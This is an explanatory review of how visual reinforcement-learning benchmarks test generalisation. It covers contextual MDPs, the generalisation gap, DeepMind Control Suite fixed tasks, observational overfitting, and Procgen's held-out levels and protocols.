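# Testing generalisation in visual control: generated levels, fixed tasks, and changed dynamics or appearance

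## What a generalisation test in visual control measures

Visual control is the problem of choosing actions from images. A program receives an image from a simulated robot or a video game, responds with a motor command or a button press, and repeats this until the task ends. Researchers compare ways of training such programs on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with agreed scoring rules. Some benchmarks score the program on exactly the task it trained on. Others test generalisation, which is whether what the program learned carries over to new conditions. These benchmarks use game levels the program has never seen, or a copy of the task with new colours, a new layout or altered physics. How much a score can show about generalisation depends equally on what changed between training and testing and what stayed the same.

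### Acting from pixels

In reinforcement learning, the program is called an agent, and the world it acts on is its environment. The agent's policy is the function, here usually a neural network, that maps what the agent sees to an action. After each action, the environment returns a new image and a reward, a number that is high when the agent is doing well. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in an episode. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy through trial and error to increase the expected return.

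During training, most algorithms shrink distant rewards by a discount factor. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 with a factor of 0.99. Benchmark scores usually leave out the discount. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that published Atari scores are therefore not quite what most agents maximise.

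An 84-by-84 colour image is a list of 21,168 numbers, many of which may be irrelevant to the next action. The first part of the network, the encoder, reduces them to a much shorter list called the representation. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) uses a fairly ordinary encoder in its simulated experiments. Four convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, feed a final layer that outputs 128 numbers. A smaller three-layer network, the policy head, chooses the action from those numbers. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) writes the representation as z = f(o), where o is the image and f is the encoder. The action depends on the image only through z, so the policy has to treat two images with the same z alike.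 If a new background moves z to values that never came up in training, the policy head receives inputs it has not learned to handle, even though the task is the same.

Behavioural cloning trains the same kind of network without any reward. It uses demonstrations from a person or a trained policy that can already do the task, recorded as pairs, each consisting of an image x and the action a that the demonstrator took on seeing it. Training raises the average of log π(a | x) over all the pairs, where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy π gives to the demonstrator's action. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) compares this to image classification, with actions in place of labels. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, however, a cloned policy's mistakes affect which images it sees next. If it steers slightly wrong, it reaches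 views the demonstrator never had, makes further mistakes there, and drifts further off course. A cloned policy therefore has to cope with some unfamiliar images even on the task it was trained on.

Researchers often use representation learning, which trains the encoder on an additional objective, such as reconstructing the image from z or giving similar vectors to altered copies of one image. Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, is simpler. In the robot-manipulation experiments just described, a random shift pads the picture by 4 pixels on each side and cuts out a new 84-by-84 window, while colour jitter varies the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can regard the altered copies as extra data or as a way of making the network ignore the alteration.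 Either way, the designer assumes that the right action stays the same when the picture changes, and this assumption can be wrong. On finger-spin, a task in which a simulated finger must keep a hinged object turning, Chen and colleagues recorded an average return of 940 for cloning without augmentation and 730 with it. They suggest that this is because the best action depends on the angle of the finger, so a rotated picture requires a different action.

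### Contexts

Kirk and colleagues describe fixed tasks, generated levels and altered tasks in one framework, the contextual Markov decision process, which they adapted from earlier work. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An agent that acts from pixels also needs an observation function, which renders the state as an image. The contextual version adds a context variable, c. The starting states, transitions, rewards and rendering may all depend on c, and only the set of actions has to stay the same.

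A context can be a random seed, an identification number or a list of settings such as a colour and a friction coefficient. It stays the same throughout an episode. Formally, the transition function gives probability zero to any move between states with different contexts. The agent may receive the context as an input, but in most visual benchmarks it has to infer what it can from the images.

The kind of generalisation being tested depends on what c controls. A new maze or a new arrangement of obstacles counts as a change in the starting state. An appearance shift changes only the observation function, as when a wall turns green but the physics and rewards stay the same. A policy that acted on the underlying state could carry on unchanged, so Zelezetsky and colleagues treat failure under such a shift as a failure of perception. A dynamics shift, such as different friction or weaker motors,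 changes the transition function, so the old actions may be wrong. A change of reward is harder to test fairly, because no single policy could do well in every context without some sign of the new goal.

Benchmark designers vary some features of an environment more often than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and many vary more than one. Kirk and colleagues explain that redrawing a scene or moving its objects takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

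A generalisation test uses a training set and a test set of contexts. The learning algorithm may use only the training set, and the score is the average return on the test set. The tests are zero-shot, meaning the policy does no further learning during testing, although a policy with a memory may still adapt within an episode.

In a fixed task, the training and test sets contain the same single context. Each episode starts from a new state drawn from the same distribution, and the appearance, dynamics and goal never change. Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, and calls both important. A fixed task can test only the first. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, likewise says that new episodes in the same real kitchen, with the same objects and camera, do not establish that a policy will work anywhere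 else.

When the contexts are seeds for a level generator, the designer can train on some seeds and test on others. The standard example is Procgen, a suite of sixteen generated video games. A policy needs more than a memory of the training levels to do well on held-out ones, but such a test varies many things at once, because a new seed may change the layout, the textures and the position of every object together. In a test variant, the policy trains in one setting and the designer changes a named factor for the test. MAGICAL, a set of imitation tasks, does this with demonstrations that all come from one version of each task. *Physical AI* sets a condition that applies to all of these designs, which is that the test must withhold the factors that the claim is about. Success on new layouts, for example, does not show that a policy can cope with new friction. The test contexts must also stay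 withheld throughout development, because if researchers repeatedly use test scores to decide which saved copy of a network to keep, those contexts become part of the training process.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

If 200 training seeds and 100 test seeds are picked at random for the same generator, both sets of levels are samples from one distribution. As in supervised learning, with enough training levels, performance on them becomes a fair guide to performance on the generator's other levels. This reasoning doesn't cover a test variant in a colour that never occurred in training, because the variant isn't a sample from the training distribution.

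Other cases lie between these two, and they can be graded when the factors have numerical values. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 falls inside the training range. With both at 0.5, each value is familiar but the combination is new. With friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5, the policy has to extrapolate. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) varies only the dynamics and uses separate sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation, with no updates to the network during evaluation.

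A low score on levels from the training generator suggests that the policy fitted peculiarities of the levels it practised on, or that it never learned the game. On an extrapolation test, a low score may instead mean that the training data didn't contain the answer. For example, if every training image had a blue background, no amount of training on those images could establish whether blue matters. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy to behave correctly at entirely unseen values of a factor. They think success there will require prior knowledge, such as assumptions about what may vary, built into the network or its training. Augmentation is one way to supply such an assumption. If a policy trained with colour jitter does well on a test with changed colours, the result is useful to an engineer, but it partly reflects how well the designer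 guessed what the test would change.

Whether researchers can run a graded test depends on how the environment exposes its contexts. Some generators accept only a seed and use it to make dozens of hidden choices, so a researcher can't tell from the seed whether a level will be long or short. Kirk and colleagues observe that the only meaningful decision left with such a generator is how many seeds to train on. If the policy then fails on a new level, the researcher has to label levels by hand or examine the generator's internals to find out why.

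The original Procgen accepts a level number and a difficulty mode, but Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) show that some levels in its easy mode are harder than some in its hard mode. Their version, *C-Procgen*, exposes more than 200 settings across the sixteen games, including the agent's speed, the size of the visible region and the complexity of a maze. A researcher can therefore change one factor, hold the others constant and attribute the drop in return to that factor. These settings also make scores harder to compare, since two laboratories can choose different ones and publish results under the same name. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not supply a standard protocol. Kirk and colleagues recommend that designers combine the approaches, using a generator for variety and direct control over the factors that matter to the research question.

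### The generalisation gap

The commonest summary of a test with separate training and test contexts is the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = average return of π on training contexts − average return of π on test contexts

Suppose policy A scores 9 in training and 6 in testing, policy B scores 5 in both, and a policy that picks its actions at random scores 1 in both.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap | Test return above random |
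|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the policies by gap alone puts A last and B level with random button-pressing, even though A has the highest test return. The random policy has a gap of zero because it learned nothing in training that it could lose in testing, and any policy that ignores its images is in much the same position. The gap can also change while test performance stays the same. A's gap doubles if it trains for longer and scores 12 on the training levels but still 6 on the new ones, and disappears if A is handicapped so that it scores 6 on both.

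Kirk and colleagues do see a use for the gap. People seldom want to use an algorithm on the benchmark games themselves, and reinforcement learning is brittle enough that a high score on one task may not carry over to another. Somebody who has to promise a certain level of performance might prefer B, whose training return accurately predicted its test return, though the promise would cover only changes like those in the test. They recommend putting test performance first and using the gap as an auxiliary measure, for breaking ties between methods or for users who care more about predictability than about the highest expected return. That seems right, because readers can calculate the gap from the two returns but not the reverse.

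The generalisation gap has other weaknesses. In a fixed task, the training and test contexts are identical, so the expected gap is zero whatever the policy does. Test contexts outside the training distribution may be easier or harder in themselves. For example, a robot with weaker motors may run more slowly under any policy, including one trained with those motors. In that case, the motors cause part of the gap, and training a second policy directly in the test setting would show how large that part is.

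A definition based on the gap has the same problem with incompetent policies. Zelezetsky and colleagues call a policy visually general if the absolute difference between its returns under the training and test appearances is below some small threshold. The random policy meets this definition. Because the difference is absolute, a policy that did much better in the new colours would fail it. Their experiments also compare returns under the changed visuals, so their results do not depend on the definition.

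Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that agents can have a small gap whether they play well or worse than random. He trained agents on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, a small budget, and ran a random policy on the same levels. In starpilot the gap was −0.23, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the agents were competent, averaging 18.35 on held-out levels against 1.67 for random play. In heist the gap was also small, at 0.71, when the agents always took their most probable action, but they averaged only 0.45 on held-out levels against 3.15 for random play. They also scored below random play on the training levels. Keshari recommends that anyone who publishes a gap evaluate one fixed copy of the network, state whether it samples its actions or takes the most probable one, fix the random draw of levels in advance, and report the random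 policy's return on both training and held-out levels, which takes minutes to measure.

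## Fixed tasks: the image versions of the DeepMind Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing learning algorithms. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, built it on MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies that touch the ground and one another. A policy controls these bodies with continuous values, such as joint torques, instead of button presses. Every task in the unmodified suite is fixed. Kirk and colleagues call such tasks singleton environments and contrast them with supervised learning, where a separate test set is standard.

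Three of the tasks recur in research on learning from images. In cheetah-run, a flat two-legged body must run, and its reward rises with forward speed up to a cap. In finger-spin, a two-jointed finger must keep a hinged object turning. In reacher-easy, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target and keep it there. Chen and colleagues trained imitation policies on all three tasks and rank reacher-easy as the easiest and cheetah-run as the hardest.

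### How the tasks run from images

The suite can give the policy the state directly as a short vector. In the image version, the policy receives a rendered image and has to infer the state from it. For a cart balancing a pole, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists 5 numbers in the state vector and 3 × 84 × 84 in the image. A single image shows positions but not velocities, so the policy is usually given the last few images together, which is called frame stacking. Three colour frames contain 63,504 numbers, and the encoder can estimate velocities from the differences between frames.

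An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, but the policy usually makes fewer decisions than that. With an action repeat of 4, the simulator applies each action four times before it returns the next image, so the policy makes only 250 decisions. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, explain that data can therefore be counted in environment steps, which include every simulator step, or in training steps, which include only the decisions. In any of these tasks, 100,000 environment steps make up 100 episodes. At the action repeats that Chen and colleagues used, those episodes contain 50,000 decisions in finger-spin and only 12,500 in reacher-easy.

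Each simulator step gives a reward between 0 and 1, including the steps the policy does not see because of action repeat, so the return ranges from 0 to 1,000. Earlier MuJoCo tasks were scored on different scales, which made an average across tasks hard to interpret. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) gives this as one motivation for the suite. Even an excellent policy usually scores below 1,000, because a perfect score requires full reward from the first step. The cheetah needs time to accelerate, and the reacher's arm has to travel to its target.

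### What changes between episodes

Every episode begins from a new random state. A variant of the cheetah code on Hugging Face picks each limited joint's angle uniformly from its range, then runs the physics for 200 steps before the episode so that the body settles. MotrixLab, a separate reimplementation of some of the tasks, documents similar rules for the other two tasks in *Finger Manipulation* and *Two-Joint Robotic Arm Control*. The table lists these rules with the settings Chen and colleagues used and the average return of the trained policies that supplied their demonstrations.

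| Task | Random in each episode | Action repeat | Decisions per episode | Demonstrator's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | Joint angles | 4 | 250 | about 827 |
| finger-spin | Finger's joint angles, angle of the hinged object | 2 | 500 | about 963 |
| reacher-easy | Arm's joint angles, position of the target | 8 | 125 | about 977 |

Everything else is the same in every episode, including the masses, motor strengths, friction, reward rule, colours, floor, lighting and camera settings. Grigsby and Qi point out that the suite's random seed determines only the robot's initial position. The target's position in reacher-easy is a borderline case. It stays fixed for a whole episode, so a designer could treat it as a context, but it is simpler to count it as part of the starting state because the image shows the target and its position comes from the same distribution in training and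 testing.

MuJoCo is deterministic, so if every episode began in the same pose, a policy could succeed by replaying one good list of motor commands, without using its images. Tassa and colleagues therefore randomise the starting state "to avoid memorised 'rote' solutions". In reacher-easy, for example, the target moves between episodes, so no single list of commands can reach it every time.

These tasks require more than memorisation. The starting states vary continuously, so a policy practically never meets the same one twice and has to respond sensibly to poses it has not seen. This can be hard for policies trained by behavioural cloning. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 250 nearly perfect demonstrations of reacher-easy, and the policies averaged 452 without augmentation and 874 with it. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, which suggests that the weaker policies had trouble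 in states that the demonstrations did not cover.

### What a high score establishes

A high return shows that an algorithm can learn the task from pixels. It also shows that the representation carries enough information about positions and velocities for the policy head to choose good actions, at least for images rendered in this one way. Grigsby and Qi cite experiments in which encoders trained on these tasks recovered the key state information.

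Scores also depend on how much data a method is given. Tassa and colleagues trained an early baseline from images for 100 million steps, the equivalent of 100,000 full episodes. It averaged 985.7 on finger-spin and 967.4 on reacher-easy, but only 523.8 on the cheetah. With enough simulation, two of the three tasks were already close to their ceiling in 2018, and much of the later progress has been in reaching such scores with fewer steps. *ResWM* (2026) reports an average of 828.7 on six common image tasks after 100,000 environment steps, a thousandth of the number used in 2018. The best competing method in its comparison averaged 822.1. The gap is less than 7 points on a scale of 1,000, so these tasks do little to distinguish the leading methods.

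Some researchers have stopped running the easier tasks. *V-Simba* (2026) tests 18 medium and hard image tasks and leaves out the easy ones "due to their low difficulty". *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) omits simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, because existing methods already score near the maximum on them. The hard tasks still leave much room for improvement. After a million environment steps, the new method in that paper averaged 700 at making a simulated dog stand, against 216 for MR.Q, a strong earlier method. The new method averaged 324 at swinging up a two-link pendulum and only 118 at making the dog run.

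These low scores measure how hard it is to learn to control a complicated body from images. Even a score of 900 on dog-run would not show whether the dog can run on a floor of another colour or with weaker legs. Tassa and colleagues expected richer tasks to need a distribution over tasks as well as over starting states.

### The case for fixed tasks

Fixed tasks remain popular partly because their scores are less noisy. When two algorithms train on the same task, a difference in return can come from the algorithms, from luck in training or from the starting states, but not from one algorithm having drawn easier levels. Tassa and colleagues acknowledge that random starts add some variance, which researchers can reduce by averaging. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), for example, averages 100 evaluation episodes of the final policy on each of 20 image tasks. In the dog-stand experiment, ten training runs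 gave a 95% confidence interval of 660 to 740, so there is little doubt that the method improved on 216.

Papers are also easier to compare when they use the same tasks, the same reward scale and similar budgets. *DyMoDreamer* and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) both allow a million environment steps per image task. But papers often choose different subsets of the suite, which makes comparison less direct. An average over six common tasks can't be compared directly with one over 18 medium and hard tasks. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* also found that most of the publications it examined gave no training curve for average or median performance on the whole suite.

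Perhaps the best argument for a fixed task is that it isolates sample efficiency, meaning how much an algorithm learns from a given amount of experience. A low score points mainly to slow learning, because the policy doesn't also have to transfer what it learned to new levels. Each task also has a state-vector version with the same body, physics and rewards, which serves as a useful control. If an algorithm scores 900 from the vector and 500 from images after the same number of steps, the difference comes from having to learn from images. *Optimistic World Models* reflects this difference in its training lengths, with 500,000 steps for tasks with state vectors and a million for tasks with images.

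A shared set of fixed tasks has a drawback that Kirk and colleagues call evaluation overfitting. Researchers try many designs and keep the ones that raise the score, so after some years the algorithms themselves may be overfitted to the benchmark. Design choices can be specific to a single task. For example, Chen and colleagues used a different action repeat value for each of their three tasks. Testing agents from new starting states can't expose this kind of tuning.

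### Observational overfitting

Fixed rendering creates a subtler problem, in which a policy relies on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the correct action equals a joint angle, s, and that the image has only two pixels. The brightness of the first pixel, x₁, shows the joint. The second, x₂, is a patch of background that happens to brighten in step with the joint, perhaps because of a shadow. The policy is linear and outputs

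a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

As long as the rendering stays the same, x₁ = x₂ = s in every image, and the policy acts perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Its return is the same whether it uses the joint alone, the background alone or any mixture. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Since the two pixels are always equal, both weights change by the same amount, and if they start at zero they both end at 0.5. Training from more starting states doesn't change this, because a new joint angle changes both pixels together.

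Now suppose new lighting reverses the background, so that x₂ = −s. A policy with weights of 1 and 0, which scored the same as the trained policy in the fixed task, still outputs s. The trained policy outputs 0.5s − 0.5s = 0, so the robot doesn't move.

Pixels that never change during training can also cause problems, because each one adds a constant to the network's calculations and training adjusts the other weights around it. A new wall colour changes that constant and can make the network's output wrong. To find out whether a policy has either weakness, a researcher has to alter the rendering, as Grigsby and Qi did with recoloured copies of the suite.

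Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name and constructed environments that isolate it. They keep the states, dynamics and rewards of a task the same and generate many "levels" that differ only in how the state becomes an observation:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f is the same in every level and stands for the useful part of the image, such as the robot. The function g_θ depends on the level's seed, θ, and stands for the background. The function h combines the two. In most experiments, it places them side by side. Because only g_θ changes, any loss of return on new levels must come from the policy's use of the background.

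In their simplest case, f and g_θ are matrices, W_c and W_θ, that copy the state into a longer list of numbers without losing information, so that W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ both equal the identity matrix. If the best action is Ps for some matrix P, then on a single training level every policy of the form

a = αPW_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)PW_θᵀ(W_θ s) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

is optimal, whatever the value of α. On a new level with seed θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s, which is generally wrong, and only the policy with α = 1 is safe. A single training level is exactly the situation in a fixed task. For a version that lasts one step, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that reads the background. In their simulations of the full problem, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions.

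Song and colleagues found a natural example of a misleading cue in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward for moving to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the policy highlighted the scoreboard, whose timer advances as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose by roughly 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The map also highlighted clouds and background textures, so the scoreboard was probably not the only misleading cue.

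Song and colleagues turned the joint positions and velocities of simulated robots into 84-by-84 images, with one half from f and the other from g_θ, and trained three convolutional networks on them. All three reached the maximum reward in training but performed differently on new levels, where they ranked in the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

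## Held-out levels from a generator: Procgen

Song and colleagues compared their results with CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) so that researchers could train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of sixteen games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They note that an earlier benchmark had divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* in the same way, but agents struggled to generalise from the few levels available and progress was hard to measure. A generator removes this limit because it can produce billions of levels.

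### CoinRun

The agent controls a character that starts at the left end of a level and must collect a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. The coin is at the right end in both training and test levels, so an agent can succeed by always heading right, as later researchers showed by moving the coin.

In the 2018 study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and, for comparison, on an unlimited supply, with a new level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Some agents used a three-layer convolutional network from early work on Atari games, and others used the IMPALA network, which has fifteen convolutional layers with shortcut connections between them.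 The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
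| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, agents completed nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones, whichever network they used. The deeper network did better than the smaller one only when it had more levels to learn from. With 4,000 levels, the gap between its success rates on training levels and new levels was under 2 percentage points, while the smaller network's was still almost 12. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on both the network and the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and closing the gap took between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes.

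Cobbe and colleagues then kept the training set at 500 levels and tried standard remedies for overfitting. Agents did better on new levels when training penalised large weights, switched off random units in the network, or covered parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. In one experiment, the environment occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one. This probably helped because a memorised sequence of moves stops working once a random move interrupts it.

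### What a seed decides

All sixteen Procgen games show the agent a 64-by-64 colour image and accept the same fifteen actions. Several borrow from arcade games such as *Frogger* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. To build a level, the program seeds a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same seed.

In CoinRun, a seed such as 40 starts a sequence of numbers that the program uses to build a level. The program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, with equal chances. Depending on the difficulty, it then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and tall each one is, and how often obstacles appear. It uses further numbers from the sequence to place the chasms, crates, saws and pacing enemies, and to choose the pictures for the background, the character and the enemies. Seed 40 always produces the same level. Seed 41 starts a different sequence, so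 its level is no more similar to level 40 than any other level is.

The seed controls different things in different games, as these six examples show.

| Game | Task | What the seed decides, apart from the artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Find a piece of cheese | The maze's size, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, and its walls |
| Heist | Collect keys, open locks and take a gem | The maze and the positions of locks and keys |
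| Leaper | Cross roads and a river | The number of lanes and the timing of cars and logs |
| StarPilot | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | The type and timing of each enemy and obstacle |
| Chaser | Collect orbs while avoiding enemies | The maze and the enemies' starting positions |
| BossFight | Destroy a large spaceship | The ship's health, its attack pattern, the number of rounds and the position of cover |

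Once the seed is set, the same actions on a level always have the same result. Even the enemies in Chaser, which seem to move at random, make decisions that depend on the seed. An agent with few training levels can therefore memorise a route through each one.

### The protocol and the normalised return

Cobbe and colleagues recommend one of two settings for a generalisation test, depending on how much computing power a laboratory has.

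| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Approximate processing time per game | 3 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours |

In both settings, a separate agent trains on each game and then plays levels from the full distribution without further learning. The test seeds come from a range of about four billion, so an agent will almost never see a training level in the test. Training all sixteen agents once takes about 48 GPU-hours in the easy setting and 384 in the hard one.

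Returns have different scales in different games, so Cobbe and colleagues normalise them before averaging:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average return, and R_max is the highest return that is possible or, in some games, an estimate of it. R_min is the return of a policy that trained with its images blanked out, so it shows how much an agent can score without seeing the game. In the hard version of Maze, R_min is 4 and R_max is 10. An agent that averages 7 gets

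(7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5

The cheese is the only reward and is worth 10, so this agent, with an average return of 7, solved 70% of its mazes, and the blind policy solved 40%. In the easy version R_min is 5, so a return of 7 would score only 0.4.

The blind policy also collects the coin on half of CoinRun's levels. The agents trained on 100 levels, described earlier, were not far above that when they completed two-thirds of new levels. A score of 1 isn't always perfect play, because R_max for StarPilot and FruitBot is the return that PPO reached after 8 billion steps, and a better agent could exceed it.

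### How many levels agents need

To measure the effect of training set size, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each hard game, always for 200 million steps. With small training sets, the agents overfitted strongly in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The standard hard test uses 500 training levels because generalisation begins to appear at about that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

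In many games, the return on the training levels also rose once the training set passed a certain size. The opposite usually happens in supervised learning, where a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of difficulties, since a larger set gives the agent more chances to learn skills on easy levels that it can then use on hard ones. In an extreme case that supports this explanation, they trained PPO on a single hand-picked difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight, because an untrained agent almost never reached a reward it could learn from.

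More variety can therefore help an agent learn to play at all, as well as generalise. The generalisation gap measures only part of this benefit, because returns on training and test levels may rise together. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that the gap is small in some games only because agents do badly on both sets of levels, as Keshari later found in heist.

Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the usual way of training on Atari games, where every episode begins at the same place. Using the easy setting, they put the levels of each game in a fixed order. The agent started each episode on the first level, moved to the next level each time it succeeded, and continued until it failed. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like ordinary progress, although they rarely got past the twentieth level. When Cobbe and colleagues tested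 the same agents on levels in random order, the agents did so badly that they had evidently learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

This result is a serious concern for fixed tasks, but more for some than for others. These agents played about twenty levels of a deterministic game, and each level was identical every time. In the DeepMind Control Suite, by contrast, starting poses are random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

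### Network size and image resolution

Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better, even though they have more capacity to memorise levels. They compared the three-layer Atari network with the IMPALA network at its normal width and with two and four times as many filters per layer, where each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The wider networks learned faster and scored higher on held-out levels after training on 500 levels. The three-layer network almost completely failed to train, although it had completed 90% of new levels in the original CoinRun, which was easier because it displayed the character's velocity in a corner of the image.

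Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, examine image size, a setting that earlier work had mostly left unchanged. They built Procgen-HD, a version of the suite that draws the same levels at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels without changing the rules or the field of view. They used it to compare IMPALA with Impoola, a variant that differs only in how it passes information from the last convolutional layer to the representation.

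IMPALA lists the output of every filter at every position in the image. The next layer needs a separate weight for each item on the list, so the number of weights grows with the square of the resolution. For the widest networks in the study, which have 128 filters in the last layer and a representation of 256 numbers, the count at the standard 64-by-64 resolution is

8 × 8 × 128 × 256 ≈ 2.1 million

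because the earlier layers shrink each side of the image by a factor of eight. At 112 by 112 it is 14 × 14 × 128 × 256, or about 6.4 million. Impoola averages each filter's output over the whole image first, which leaves 128 × 256, or about 33,000 weights, at any resolution.

After standard training on 200 easy levels, agents with either network scored about 0.9 on those levels in most configurations. On new levels, the best IMPALA result was 0.527, at 80 by 80 pixels, and the best Impoola result was 0.674, at 112 by 112. These are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. For the widest Impoola network, the gap between scores on training and new levels fell from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest.

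The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, such as StarPilot and Dodgeball. Some failures on new levels may therefore come from images too coarse to show a projectile clearly, and not only from memorising the training levels. Consistent with this, a higher resolution still helped Impoola, though by less, when Trumpp and colleagues trained agents on unlimited levels, where memorising is of little use. However, training at 112 by 112 pixels takes about 2.7 times as long as at 64 by 64.

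Even the best of these agents fall well short of a perfect score on new levels. They are small convolutional networks trained from scratch with PPO, one game at a time. Most published Procgen scores come from similar networks trained with PPO or a closely related algorithm. These scores aren't evidence about large pretrained models, which may have learned from a huge variety of images before training on any game.

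Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which set a record for held-out levels at the time, used the easy protocol. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses eight games in the hard setting and trains for 50 million steps, a quarter of the recommended number. Trumpp and colleagues train for 100 million steps in the hard setting. A shorter run changes both training and test scores, so a fair comparison has to match the games, difficulty, number of steps and averaging rule.

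### Hidden games in the NeurIPS 2020 competition

Researchers who develop an algorithm on sixteen public games can end up with settings that suit only those games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that tested for this with four hidden games: Caterpillar, Gem Journey, Hovercraft and Safe Zone. Contestants submitted the code for a learning algorithm instead of a trained network. The organisers ran the code on each game, including the hidden ones, and tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels.

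Training was limited to 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor. The final round had two tracks, one limited to 200 training levels per game and one with unlimited levels. Each entry had three trials and was scored by its best average over all twenty games.

| Entry | Score with 200 levels | Rank | Score with unlimited levels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI, the winning team | 0.608 | 1 | 0.768 | 1 |
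| MSRL | 0.529 | 2 | 0.670 | 7 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 8 | 0.734 | 2 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.200 | 11 | 0.370 | 11 |

MSRL and Schapke nearly swapped ranks between the tracks, which suggests that learning a game quickly and generalising from few levels are partly separate abilities. But finalists could enter different code in each track, so a finalist's two scores may come from different algorithms.

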